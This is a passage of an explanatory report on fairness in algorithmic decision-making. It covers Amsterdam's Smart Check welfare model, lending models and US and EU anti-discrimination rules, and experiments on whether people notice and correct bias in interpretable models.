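The agency's choice of whom to help affects the gap between Germans and non-Germans far more than the type of model does. With boosted trees, non-Germans are 6 points less likely than Germans to get help under one policy and 23 points more likely under another. Under the Austrian-style policy, the four models differ from one another by at most 4 points, except for the plain regression at 25%, which has almost no gap but is clearly the least accurate model.

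Leaving out gender and nationality did not make the groups equal. The actual share of unemployment spells that became long-term was 2 percentage points lower for non-Germans than for Germans. Most of the models considerably exaggerated that difference, because other variables carried the same information as the omitted ones. The differences shrank but did not disappear when Kern and colleagues compared only people with a high school diploma.

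The study also gives another estimate of how much predictive performance a readable model loses. If the agency helped the 10% of people with the highest predicted risk, boosted trees would find 29.2% of the 11,508 long-term unemployed and the penalised regression 27.4%, a difference of about 200 people. The regression uses 157 variables, so it is readable only in the sense that each weight is visible. A shorter one would be easier to read but might find fewer people.

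Kern and colleagues compared only who gets selected, not who gets wrongly passed over, so their results don't show which model's errors are fairest. They cite one study that examined errors, by Sam Desiere and Ludo Struyven, on the Flemish employment service. In that study, a statistical model was more accurate than a simple rule but had a larger gap in false positive rates between migrants and other jobseekers. This is some evidence that simple rules are fairer, though it comes from only one rule in one region.

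### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had strong reasons to be careful with welfare algorithms. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 after the authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of cheating on child care benefits. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to flag welfare applications for closer review. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so a wrong flag harms applicants even if they eventually get the money.

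The model was an explainable boosting machine with 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It used no protected attributes, and the city tried to avoid obvious proxies such as postcodes. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. This is close to an ideal transparent model by the standards of the debate so far.

The city learned the weights from about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether staff had judged the case "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this judgement was subjective, so the labels could reflect the staff's biases.

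The city's openness gave the people affected some influence over the design. The city presented its plans to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, and dropped age and several other variables after hearing its comments. The council still wanted the city to stop. In March 2022 it wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment was out of proportion to the problem, but the city continued.

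### The first test and the choice of a fairness measure

In 2022 the city ran the model on recent applications, and staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports gives the results for the original model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the methods behind its investigation.

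| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

The model was therefore much more likely to flag foreigners, even though nationality was not one of its inputs. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

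The disparity is reversed in the last row, where the model's flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. Since the two groups differed in how often an investigation was justified, no adjustment could have equalised every row, so the city had to choose which to equalise. It chose the third row, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

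That choice is understandable, but the measure depends on how many people in the group have done nothing wrong. It equals the false positive rate multiplied by their share of the group. In these figures that share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, but the ratio on the city's measure was only 1.3. In a group where few people had done nothing wrong, the measure could be low even if the model flagged nearly all of them.

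The same figures imply that about half of these applications did warrant investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The tested cases were probably not typical, so the percentages are better evidence of differences between groups than of an ordinary applicant's risk.

### Reweighting the past

The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they reduced the bias. They used reweighting, which gives some past cases more influence in training than others. In its standard form, each case's weight is the number of cases with the same group and label that would be expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

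Suppose the training data held 50 Western and 50 non-Western cases, and staff had labelled 20 of the Western cases and 30 of the non-Western ones investigation-worthy. If the label were unrelated to group, each group would have 25 such cases. The 30 non-Western cases therefore get a weight of 25/30, or 0.83, and the 20 Western ones get 25/20, or 1.25. For the cases staff had cleared, the weights are reversed, with 1.25 for non-Western cases and 0.83 for Western ones. The algorithm then learns from weighted data in which both groups have the same share of investigation-worthy cases.

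The method used nationality only during training, so the finished model still had the same kind of readable curves and no nationality variable. On the 2022 applications, the model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants almost equally often. In internal tests, it appeared to be about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

However, some of the unfairness had shifted to other measures and groups. The gap in how often a flag was wrong grew, as expected from the arithmetic. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model, which already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, now did so by an even wider margin. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

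### The pilot in which the bias reversed

The city then piloted the model on all of the nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and this time the flags had consequences. The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the system in the Algorithm Register.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding cases that warranted investigation. In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

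Nobody has established why the bias reversed. One problem was that the cut-off of 0.56 flagged too many people. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, far more than in everyday work, so the scores were too high. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have fixed this easily, but the threshold problem would not explain why the errors shifted from one group to another.

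The reweighting may have overcorrected. The city tuned it to old cases, and if applicants in 2023 had different assets or housing histories, a correction that balanced the groups in 2022 could easily have reversed the bias. This would explain the change for Dutch applicants better than the change for women, because the city had not reweighted by sex. The reweighting could still have affected women indirectly if the variables whose curves changed most were distributed differently among women and men.

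The standard for counting a flag as wrong might also have changed. Whether a flag counts as wrong depends on an investigator's decision, and those decisions were open to interpretation.

Chance could also explain the reversal for women. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If the rate for men was 20%, it would occur by chance only about one time in thirty. Lighthouse Reports gives the relative difference without a margin of error, so the reversal deserves less confidence than the headline suggests. The failure to reduce investigations is harder to attribute to chance.

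The data have other limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test cases, and its figures for the reweighted model differ somewhat from those in its bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which broadly match the city's internal documents.

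### Rotterdam, and the caseworkers who took over again

Rotterdam scored welfare recipients with a fraud model and told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. Journalists checked the model themselves and reported in 2023 that it was biased against groups including women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Rotterdam suspended the model.

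Amsterdam found most of the problems itself, and it found the first ones before they harmed any applicant. It gave Lighthouse Reports the code and several versions of the model as soon as the newsroom asked, whereas similar requests elsewhere had taken more than a year. Journalists could then confirm the city's results and add the finding about parents. Most of these advantages came from the city's willingness to test the model and share the results. The same counts by nationality and sex would have exposed the same gaps in a random forest. The explainable boosting machine added a way to see how an individual applicant's score came about, but that did not prevent or reveal the bias.

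Openness also did not keep the public record up to date. The version of the register entry last changed in September 2025 lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The pilot had cast doubt on that claim two years earlier.

The existing process was biased too. As a baseline for the model, the city had measured which applicants its caseworkers wrongly sent for investigation. Like the model in the pilot, they made this mistake more often with women than with men, and more often with Dutch applicants than with others. The model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications, and nobody knows which was more biased.

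Stopping Smart Check put those caseworkers back in charge. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said this meant choosing a process with its own biases. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council, who had opposed Smart Check from the start, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

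## Lending: excluded variables, reasons for refusal and fairer alternatives

Amsterdam chose to leave sex and nationality out of Smart Check. In the United States, the law bars lenders from using an applicant's race or sex. It also requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused.

### Women's loans when gender is left out

In 2019, Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the Apple Card, turned down a woman's request for a higher credit limit. Her credit record was better than her husband's, but his limit was 20 times hers. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, New York's financial regulator found no violation because the lender hadn't used gender data to develop its algorithms.

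Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, tested whether withholding gender from lending models protects women. They trained logistic regression and machine-learning models on a large public dataset of consumer loans from Home Credit, an international lender, and simulated three legal regimes. Singapore lets lenders collect and use gender. Canada and the EU let them collect it but not use it in individual decisions. The United States generally forbids both, though it allows collection for mortgages.

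Removing gender from the machine-learning models increased discrimination by a factor of nearly 2.8 and cut profits by about 0.25%. The measure of discrimination compares the repayment rates of approved men and approved women. If approved women repay more often, the lender has probably held them to a higher standard.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%. Among applicants with three years of work experience, men default 11% of the time and women 7%. A lender that knows each applicant's gender approves these women and refuses these men. If it doesn't know, and 80% of its past borrowers with that much experience were men, it estimates a single risk of 10.2% and refuses everyone. If it gave the women's records enough weight in training to count for half, the estimate would be 9% and it would approve everyone,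 including the men, whose risk is above its limit. Kelley and colleagues found that rebalancing of this kind reduced discrimination but lowered accuracy and profit by varying amounts.

Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, reports that the machine-learning models were less discriminatory, more accurate and more profitable than logistic regression under all three regimes. Kelley and colleagues attribute the discrimination in logistic regression to omitted-variable bias. In the machine-learning models, they trace it to changes in training when gender is missing, such as changes in which variables the procedure constructs and selects.

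A second model could predict applicants' gender from their other details with up to 91% accuracy, and using that prediction as a proxy for gender removed almost 70% of the discrimination against women. Kelley and colleagues present this as legally permissible, but an American lender that did this would be taking a legal risk.

The study's measure has a weakness, because if women are safer borrowers on average, approved women may repay more often than approved men even when the lender applies the same risk limit to both. The figure of "2.8 times" could also describe a small gap that became somewhat larger. The tiny change in profit suggests that removing gender changed few decisions, or mostly ones about people close to the limit. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that leaving gender out of a simple model protects women.

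### Flexible mortgage models and minority borrowers

Black and Hispanic mortgage borrowers are less likely than white borrowers to benefit when a more accurate random forest replaces logistic regression. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Predictably Unequal*, using data on more than nine million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013.

There are two possible reasons. The forest might infer borrowers' race from their other details, which the paper calls triangulation, or it might just be better at fitting curves. Slides by Fuster and colleagues show how curve-fitting alone can hurt a group whose members vary more.

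Suppose the true risk of default is 3% + 1% × x², where x measures how far some characteristic lies above or below the average. The mean of x is zero in both the majority and the minority, but its variance is 0.75 in the majority, who make up 80% of borrowers, and 2 in the minority. If x is distributed symmetrically, the best-fitting straight line is flat and predicts a 4% risk for everyone. A model that can fit the curve correctly predicts an average risk of 3.75% for the majority and 5% for the minority, without inferring anyone's race. Pricing loans by the straight line would undercharge the minority as a whole, but overcharge minority borrowers close to the average, whose true risk is about 3%.

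To separate the two reasons, Fuster and colleagues added race to the models. Once logistic regression includes a borrower's race, any further gain from a random forest can't come from inferring it. Inferring race (triangulation) accounted for less than a tenth of the gain in accuracy, and flexibility for the rest. The exact split depends on whether race or flexibility is added first, but the conclusion doesn't. So forcing lenders back to logistic regression would mostly remove the more flexible fit and do little to stop racial inference, at least on these mortgage data.

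Whether minority borrowers lose overall is less clear. In a VoxEU column, the researchers write that the unequal effects appear in interest rates, while machine learning benefits disadvantaged groups in approval decisions. A Black applicant near the approval cutoff might get a mortgage only because of the random forest, while another who would have qualified anyway might pay a higher rate. These results come from a simple model of competition between lenders, not from actual loans made using the forest.

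### A five-variable model or an audited black box

Regulators could require lenders to use short models, or let them use black boxes and audit them. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compared these policies on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The models predicted default within two years, and none used race as an input. The black box was a set of boosted trees with 518 variables, and the short model was a linear regression with five. The lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

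In an audit, the regulator picks five variables, fits a regression to the black box's predictions, and tells the lender what the five weights must be. The lender then corrects its score:

new score = old score + Σ (required weight − current weight) × variable

The sum includes the five variables and a constant, and the rest of the black box stays the same. One variable was the share of a borrower's past accounts that had ever been overdue. The regulator lowered its weight in predicting default from 0.256 to 0.143. For a borrower whose share was ten percentage points higher, this reduced the predicted risk by 1.1 points.

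A general audit uses the variables that best predict repayment, while a targeted audit uses those that best predict whether the applicant belongs to a minority. The approval gap below is the majority's approval rate minus the minority's, measured on the 20% of the data that the researchers held back.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Black box, no audit | 4.6 | 0.0934 |
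| Lender's five-variable model | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Regulator's preferred five-variable model | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Black box, general audit | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Black box, targeted audit | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

The short model has an 18% higher error than the unaudited black box but is much more equal, which is some of the best evidence in lending that simple models are fairer. With either audit, the black box does better than both short models on both measures.

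Blattner and colleagues also prove that when a regulator and a lender want different things, auditing is better if a few variables describe the difference between their preferred models more accurately than they describe the regulator's preferred model. Short models can be better if the lender's aims are very different from the regulator's, or if the audit can't capture the difference between their preferred models.

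Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations is weaker against this kind of audit. The five-variable summary describes the black box poorly, but nobody has to trust it, because the regulator uses it to change the model and then counts approvals.

The comparison puts transparent models at a disadvantage, though. A regression could use many more than five of the 518 variables and still be readable, and an additive model with more curves might have come close to the boosted trees. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows as much about borrowers as the lender does, which is rarely true in practice. The gap is zero only at the 85% cut-off. After the targeted audit, the majority's average predicted chance of repaying was still 4.0 points higher than the minority's, down from 10.1, so a different cut-off could produce a gap again.

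### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender can also look for a fairer model without a regulator's help. The models in a Rashomon set can treat groups very differently, as the late-payment and overdraft trees did. American lawyers call the fairer model a less discriminatory alternative. Under the traditional rules on unequal impact, business need is no defence if another practice would meet the same need with a smaller gap between groups.

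As a calculation, the lender looks for the model f with the smallest gap(f) such that

error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε

where f₀ is its current model and ε is the loss of accuracy it has to accept. Nobody has settled how large ε should be. The online lender Upstart let the law firm Relman Colfax search for alternatives to its model. The firm's final report, in 2024, described an impasse over whether a fairer model predicted well enough for Upstart to have to adopt it.

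Lenders can search for fairer alternatives using predictions, outcomes, and each applicant's group or a good estimate of it, even if the model isn't readable. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the lending rules, reported on credit card lenders whose scoring models could have more than 1,000 inputs. Using open-source software, its examiners found alternative models that appeared to reduce disparities substantially while predicting about as well.

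Readable models make it easier to know when to stop looking for a fairer alternative. In 2024, Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun published a search method for models that add up weighted variables. It either finds a less discriminatory model that meets the lender's accuracy requirements or proves that no model of that form does. On consumer finance data, they found that ordinary training can produce gaps between groups that a lender could have avoided. There is no practical equivalent for large neural networks or boosted trees, so a lender that searches those and finds nothing may not have searched well. But the proof covers only weighted sums of the chosen variables, so a black-box model might still be less discriminatory and meet the same accuracy requirements.

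Without such a method, people try many models. Mukhopadhyay (2021), in *InfoGram and Admissible Machine Learning*, quotes a practitioner who ran 40,000 random forests in search of a fair one. The model chosen by such a search will usually look fairer than it is. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of five points, and chance moves each measured gap by about one point, independently of the others. The smallest measured gap will typically be about 2.5 points. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argue for similar reasons that nobody can reliably compare candidate models without data held back from the search.

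Mukhopadhyay's own approach is to choose the variables first. It scores each variable X by

H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, X)

where Y is default, S is the applicant's age and gender, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A high score means that X says a lot about default that age and gender don't. On data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, this led to a tree with only four splits, based mainly on how promptly people had paid in the last two months. It was right 82.65% of the time, compared with 83% for a neural network and about 78% for predicting that nobody defaults.

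So a very short lending model can leave out age and gender with almost no loss of performance. But the score is a weak test of fairness. Late payment in the earlier table would pass it easily, yet the tree based on late payment flags men far more often than women, so the lender still has to count approvals by group.

### The end of the federal effects test

Until July 2026, American lenders had a strong legal reason to look for fairer alternatives. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), from the consumer law group NCLC, traces the regulation's "effects test" to 1977. The test made lenders liable for unjustified unequal impact even if they didn't intend it.

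In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from this kind of liability. In November, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The rule was published on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July.

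Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) sets out both sides of the legal dispute over whether the Act's wording covers discriminatory effects. The CFPB argues that the Act doesn't mention effects and that the old test relied on legislative history. Its opponents answer that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and that the Supreme Court treated similar wording as covering effects in *Griggs*, the high school diploma case.

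The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB over the new rule on 27 May. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, test lenders' models for bias. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that both companies expect less business now that federal credit rules no longer require banks to check algorithms for accidental bias. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and briefing is scheduled to run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second suit on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

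As of early December 2026, the revised rule is in force. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and lenders may not deliberately use a neutral variable as a stand-in for race. Mortgage lenders can also still face claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court has read that act as allowing claims about unequal impact (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Subpart A*, 2026).

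State law can matter too. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its underwriting. The state's attorney general objected, among other things, to a variable that measured the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The variable was easy to understand, but the state complained that Earnest hadn't tested its effects.

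A regulator can still look for unequal treatment by reading a short model's list of inputs, but finding unequal impact takes data on outcomes, which fewer American lenders now have to collect and study. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) examines what financial firms had done to reduce algorithmic discrimination before the rules changed, and finds that specific features of the regulations shaped their efforts. If so, some firms will probably do less to reduce discrimination under the new rules.

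### Reasons for refusal

The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), amends the provisions on unequal impact, on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes, but leaves the duty to give reasons for refusals unchanged. A lender must still give the specific, principal reasons for refusing someone, or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant didn't reach the minimum score isn't enough. The CFPB wrote in 2022 that using a complicated algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from this duty.

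The rules don't require a readable model. Lenders that use black-box models usually rely on a post hoc method such as SHAP, which divides the difference between an applicant's score and an average score among the variables. The lender then reports the variables that lowered the score most. Other methods can divide the same score differently, and the applicant can't check which is right.

A points table avoids that problem, since everyone can see how many points each answer earned. But it doesn't always produce a single reason for refusal, because the official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one comparison. A lender may compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed.

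| | Applicant | All applicants | People who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 32 |

Compared with all applicants, this person lost 15 points on income and 10 on payment history, so the main reason for refusal is income. Compared with applicants who just passed, this person lost 5 points on income and 12 on payment history, so the main reason is payment history. Either reason would be accurate in a refusal letter, but the applicant would try to fix different things depending on which one the letter gave.

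Lenders also explain refusals to each applicant separately. A woman who learns from a refusal letter that her short work history counted against her can correct a mistake in it, but she can't tell from the letter that the lender would have approved her if it had known that women with her history usually repay.

### What European law requires

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on how much a person can demand to know about a credit score. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which people in such cases are entitled to under the General Data Protection Regulation.

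The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula or a full list of the steps is not enough. Telling her how much the result would have changed with different personal data might be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

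This partly answers Rudin's complaint that European law doesn't clearly require explanations to be accurate, because the Court would not accept an explanation of a procedure the company didn't use. But it gives lenders no general reason to switch to transparent models. A lender can rerun an application through a black box with a higher income and show that the applicant would have passed with €200 more a month. A bank with a 40-curve additive model would still have to write a plain explanation, because publishing the curves wouldn't be enough.

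The EU's AI Act adds requirements for systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. They will also have to make the system transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output, but the model doesn't have to be one that a person can follow from start to finish. A refused applicant will have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

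These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation applies to decisions made with high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect on lending before then. It is also not entirely clear whether the Act covers the simplest models. European Commission guidelines from February 2025 left room to argue that some uses of logistic regression fall outside its definition of AI. If that argument holds, a bank using a plain regression would have fewer duties than one using boosted trees, even if the regression produced a larger approval gap.

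## Whether people find and correct unfairness in models they can read

A readable model protects applicants only if someone reads it, notices what is wrong and fixes it. Researchers have tested each step, but rarely all three together and rarely with a protected attribute. The best-known success involves a pneumonia model.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But another method in the project produced readable rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

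*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit would have sent some of these patients home.

The project team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. The team could have corrected this, but had no way to tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients, although its AUC was about 0.02 lower on one dataset and 0.09 lower on another. The logistic regression model had learned the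 same pattern about asthma, but changing one weight was enough to fix it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data from 14,199 of the project's patients, 11% of whom had died, to train an early version of the explainable boosting machine. They also applied the same method to a much larger set of records to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives each model's AUC.

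| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Additive model without pair terms | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |

The additive model did about as well as the best black box on both tasks. Its small lead on pneumonia could be partly luck, since only about 470 of the test patients died.

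The new model showed the asthma pattern again. It also showed two similar patterns that the original project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds heart disease and suggests that these patients seem to be at lower risk because they watch their breathing more closely and get care sooner. The 1990s team had a readable logistic regression trained on the same patients. If it also gave these conditions negative weights, the patterns were visible for 20 years and nobody acted on them.

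An analyst can repair the additive model by setting the asthma term to zero, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk, and leaving the other curves alone. This is safer than deleting the asthma column and retraining, which would let wheezing and chronic lung disease absorb part of the effect. Yang and Dobbie's correction for race relies on the same idea. Caruana and colleagues describe the repair as a demonstration. In 2022, Zijie Wang and colleagues, including Caruana, published an editing tool for such models and reported that doctors had begun using it to fix pneumonia and sepsis models.

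Asthma was an easy case, though, because doctors know that it makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the term was obviously wrong. It is also a spurious medical variable, not a protected attribute. A loan officer who sees that being a woman lowers the predicted risk of default has no comparable knowledge of what the term should be. Microsoft's *The importance of intelligibility and transparency in machine learning* recommends editable additive models for credit and reoffending, where bias by race, gender and nationality is a concern, but gives no results from editing them.

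The age curve in the pneumonia model is closer to the problem that lenders and courts face. The risk jumps at about 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's insurance and habits, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it. The second jump could also be an artefact of the model. If doctors give very old patients less care, the second jump reflects age discrimination, but readers can't tell from the curve whether doctors do this.

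Size is another obstacle, because nobody is likely to check every term in a large model, even though a doctor can check any one of them. The hospital readmission model has more than 4,400 terms, so Caruana and colleagues examined only the six largest for each of three patients.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Unlike Caruana and colleagues, who are experts and were looking for problems, most people who use a model are trying to get through a list of cases. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how such users behave in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online.

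Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two variables (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how much of the model participants could see.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-variable formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an eight-variable black box did, even though both groups would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model.

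The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, the model's price was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when 750 new participants did the task with prices a tenth as high.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. Two further experiments fit that explanation. When 1,000 participants had to write down their own estimates before they saw the model, seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the last experiment, with 800 people, those who saw the formula again made smaller corrections, but a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms removed most or all of the difference. A welfare office could cheaply adopt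 the first remedy by asking caseworkers to judge a file before they see its score.

The participants were laypeople who earned at most $2.50 and had nothing at stake. Their task was to catch one bad prediction, which is different from noticing an unfair variable. The formula got in the way of participants using the model, but it helped the researchers examine it. They saw from the formula that the model overvalued bathrooms and designed the apartment example to exploit this, which they say would have been harder with a black box.

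Even specialists can misread a model. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use either an additive model's charts or a post hoc explanation tool on data with planted faults, then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could correctly describe what the charts showed. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested models for public policy and did not find the interpretable ones more explainable.

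### Trees that look fair and words that look unfair

People may also judge a model to be fair for reasons unrelated to how it treats people. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction*, Lünich and Keller (2024) showed each of 1,047 German students one of four decision trees for predicting who would drop out of university. The tree had either two levels or up to five, and a note below it gave its accuracy as 95% or 65%.

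Students who saw the shorter tree rated both its explanation and its results as fairer. The effects were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation for the explanation and a fifth for the results. The stated accuracy made no difference to either rating, although students had noticed it and the less accurate tree would misjudge 35 of every 100 students, compared with 5 for the other.

One question was whether the predictions put anyone at an undue disadvantage. Students could not have worked that out from the tree, which came with no error rates for any group. Lünich and Keller had left potentially discriminatory variables out of all four trees, so the experiment doesn't test whether students would spot one. It does suggest that people judge a short tree to be somewhat fairer than they have evidence for.

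Seeing that a model uses a sensitive variable can change people's decisions without improving their judgement. In a 2024 experiment by Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl, participants guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They saw an AI's recommendation, and the words that influenced it were highlighted. When the highlighted words were plainly about gender, participants thought the AI was less fair and overruled more of its stereotyped recommendations. When the words seemed relevant to the job, participants accepted more of its stereotyped mistakes. Neither kind of highlighting helped them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

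The decisions in the first case did become less stereotyped, so showing sensitive variables has some use. But participants were reacting to how the words looked, which is a poor way to catch proxies, because a proxy such as late payment or a past missed court date looks relevant.

### Copying a secret score into a readable model

Auditors can also start from a model's outputs, which is often their only option when the owner keeps the formula secret. In *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2017) make a readable copy of the secret score by fitting an additive model to it, a technique called distillation. They fit a second additive model to the actual outcomes for the same people. Both models include race, sex and any other variables that might matter, even if the original score doesn't use them.

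They then compare what each variable contributes to the two models, after putting both on a common scale:

difference = contribution to the score − contribution to the outcome

If the 95% confidence interval for this difference excludes zero, they treat it as a sign of bias. For example, if being a woman raises the score more than it raises the recorded rate of rearrest, the score overstates women's risk.

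For 6,172 defendants from the Broward County data, the two models broadly agreed about prior offences. Compared with recorded rearrests, COMPAS scores were too high for Black defendants and for women, and too low for white defendants, for men and for people aged 18 or 19. The method doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular variable beforehand. However, when Tan and colleagues used logistic regression for the copy instead, the age difference disappeared, because one straight line can't show that a score is wrong only for teenagers.

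The copy of COMPAS accounts for only about half of the variation in scores, with a typical error of 1.99 points on a ten-point scale. For loan grades from the online lender Lending Club, where more of the inputs were public, the copy accounted for about 97% of the variation. COMPAS doesn't use race, so the race curve in its copy probably stands in for missing questionnaire answers that correlate with race. Distillation is therefore useful for detecting the combined effect of proxies, but the curve doesn't show how COMPAS calculates scores.

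Tan and colleagues also tested whether the method would detect a known bias. They picked half of the defendants at random, added a point to their scores and subtracted a point from everyone else's. The method detected the difference, but a two-point gap is large, so the test doesn't show that the method would detect a small one.

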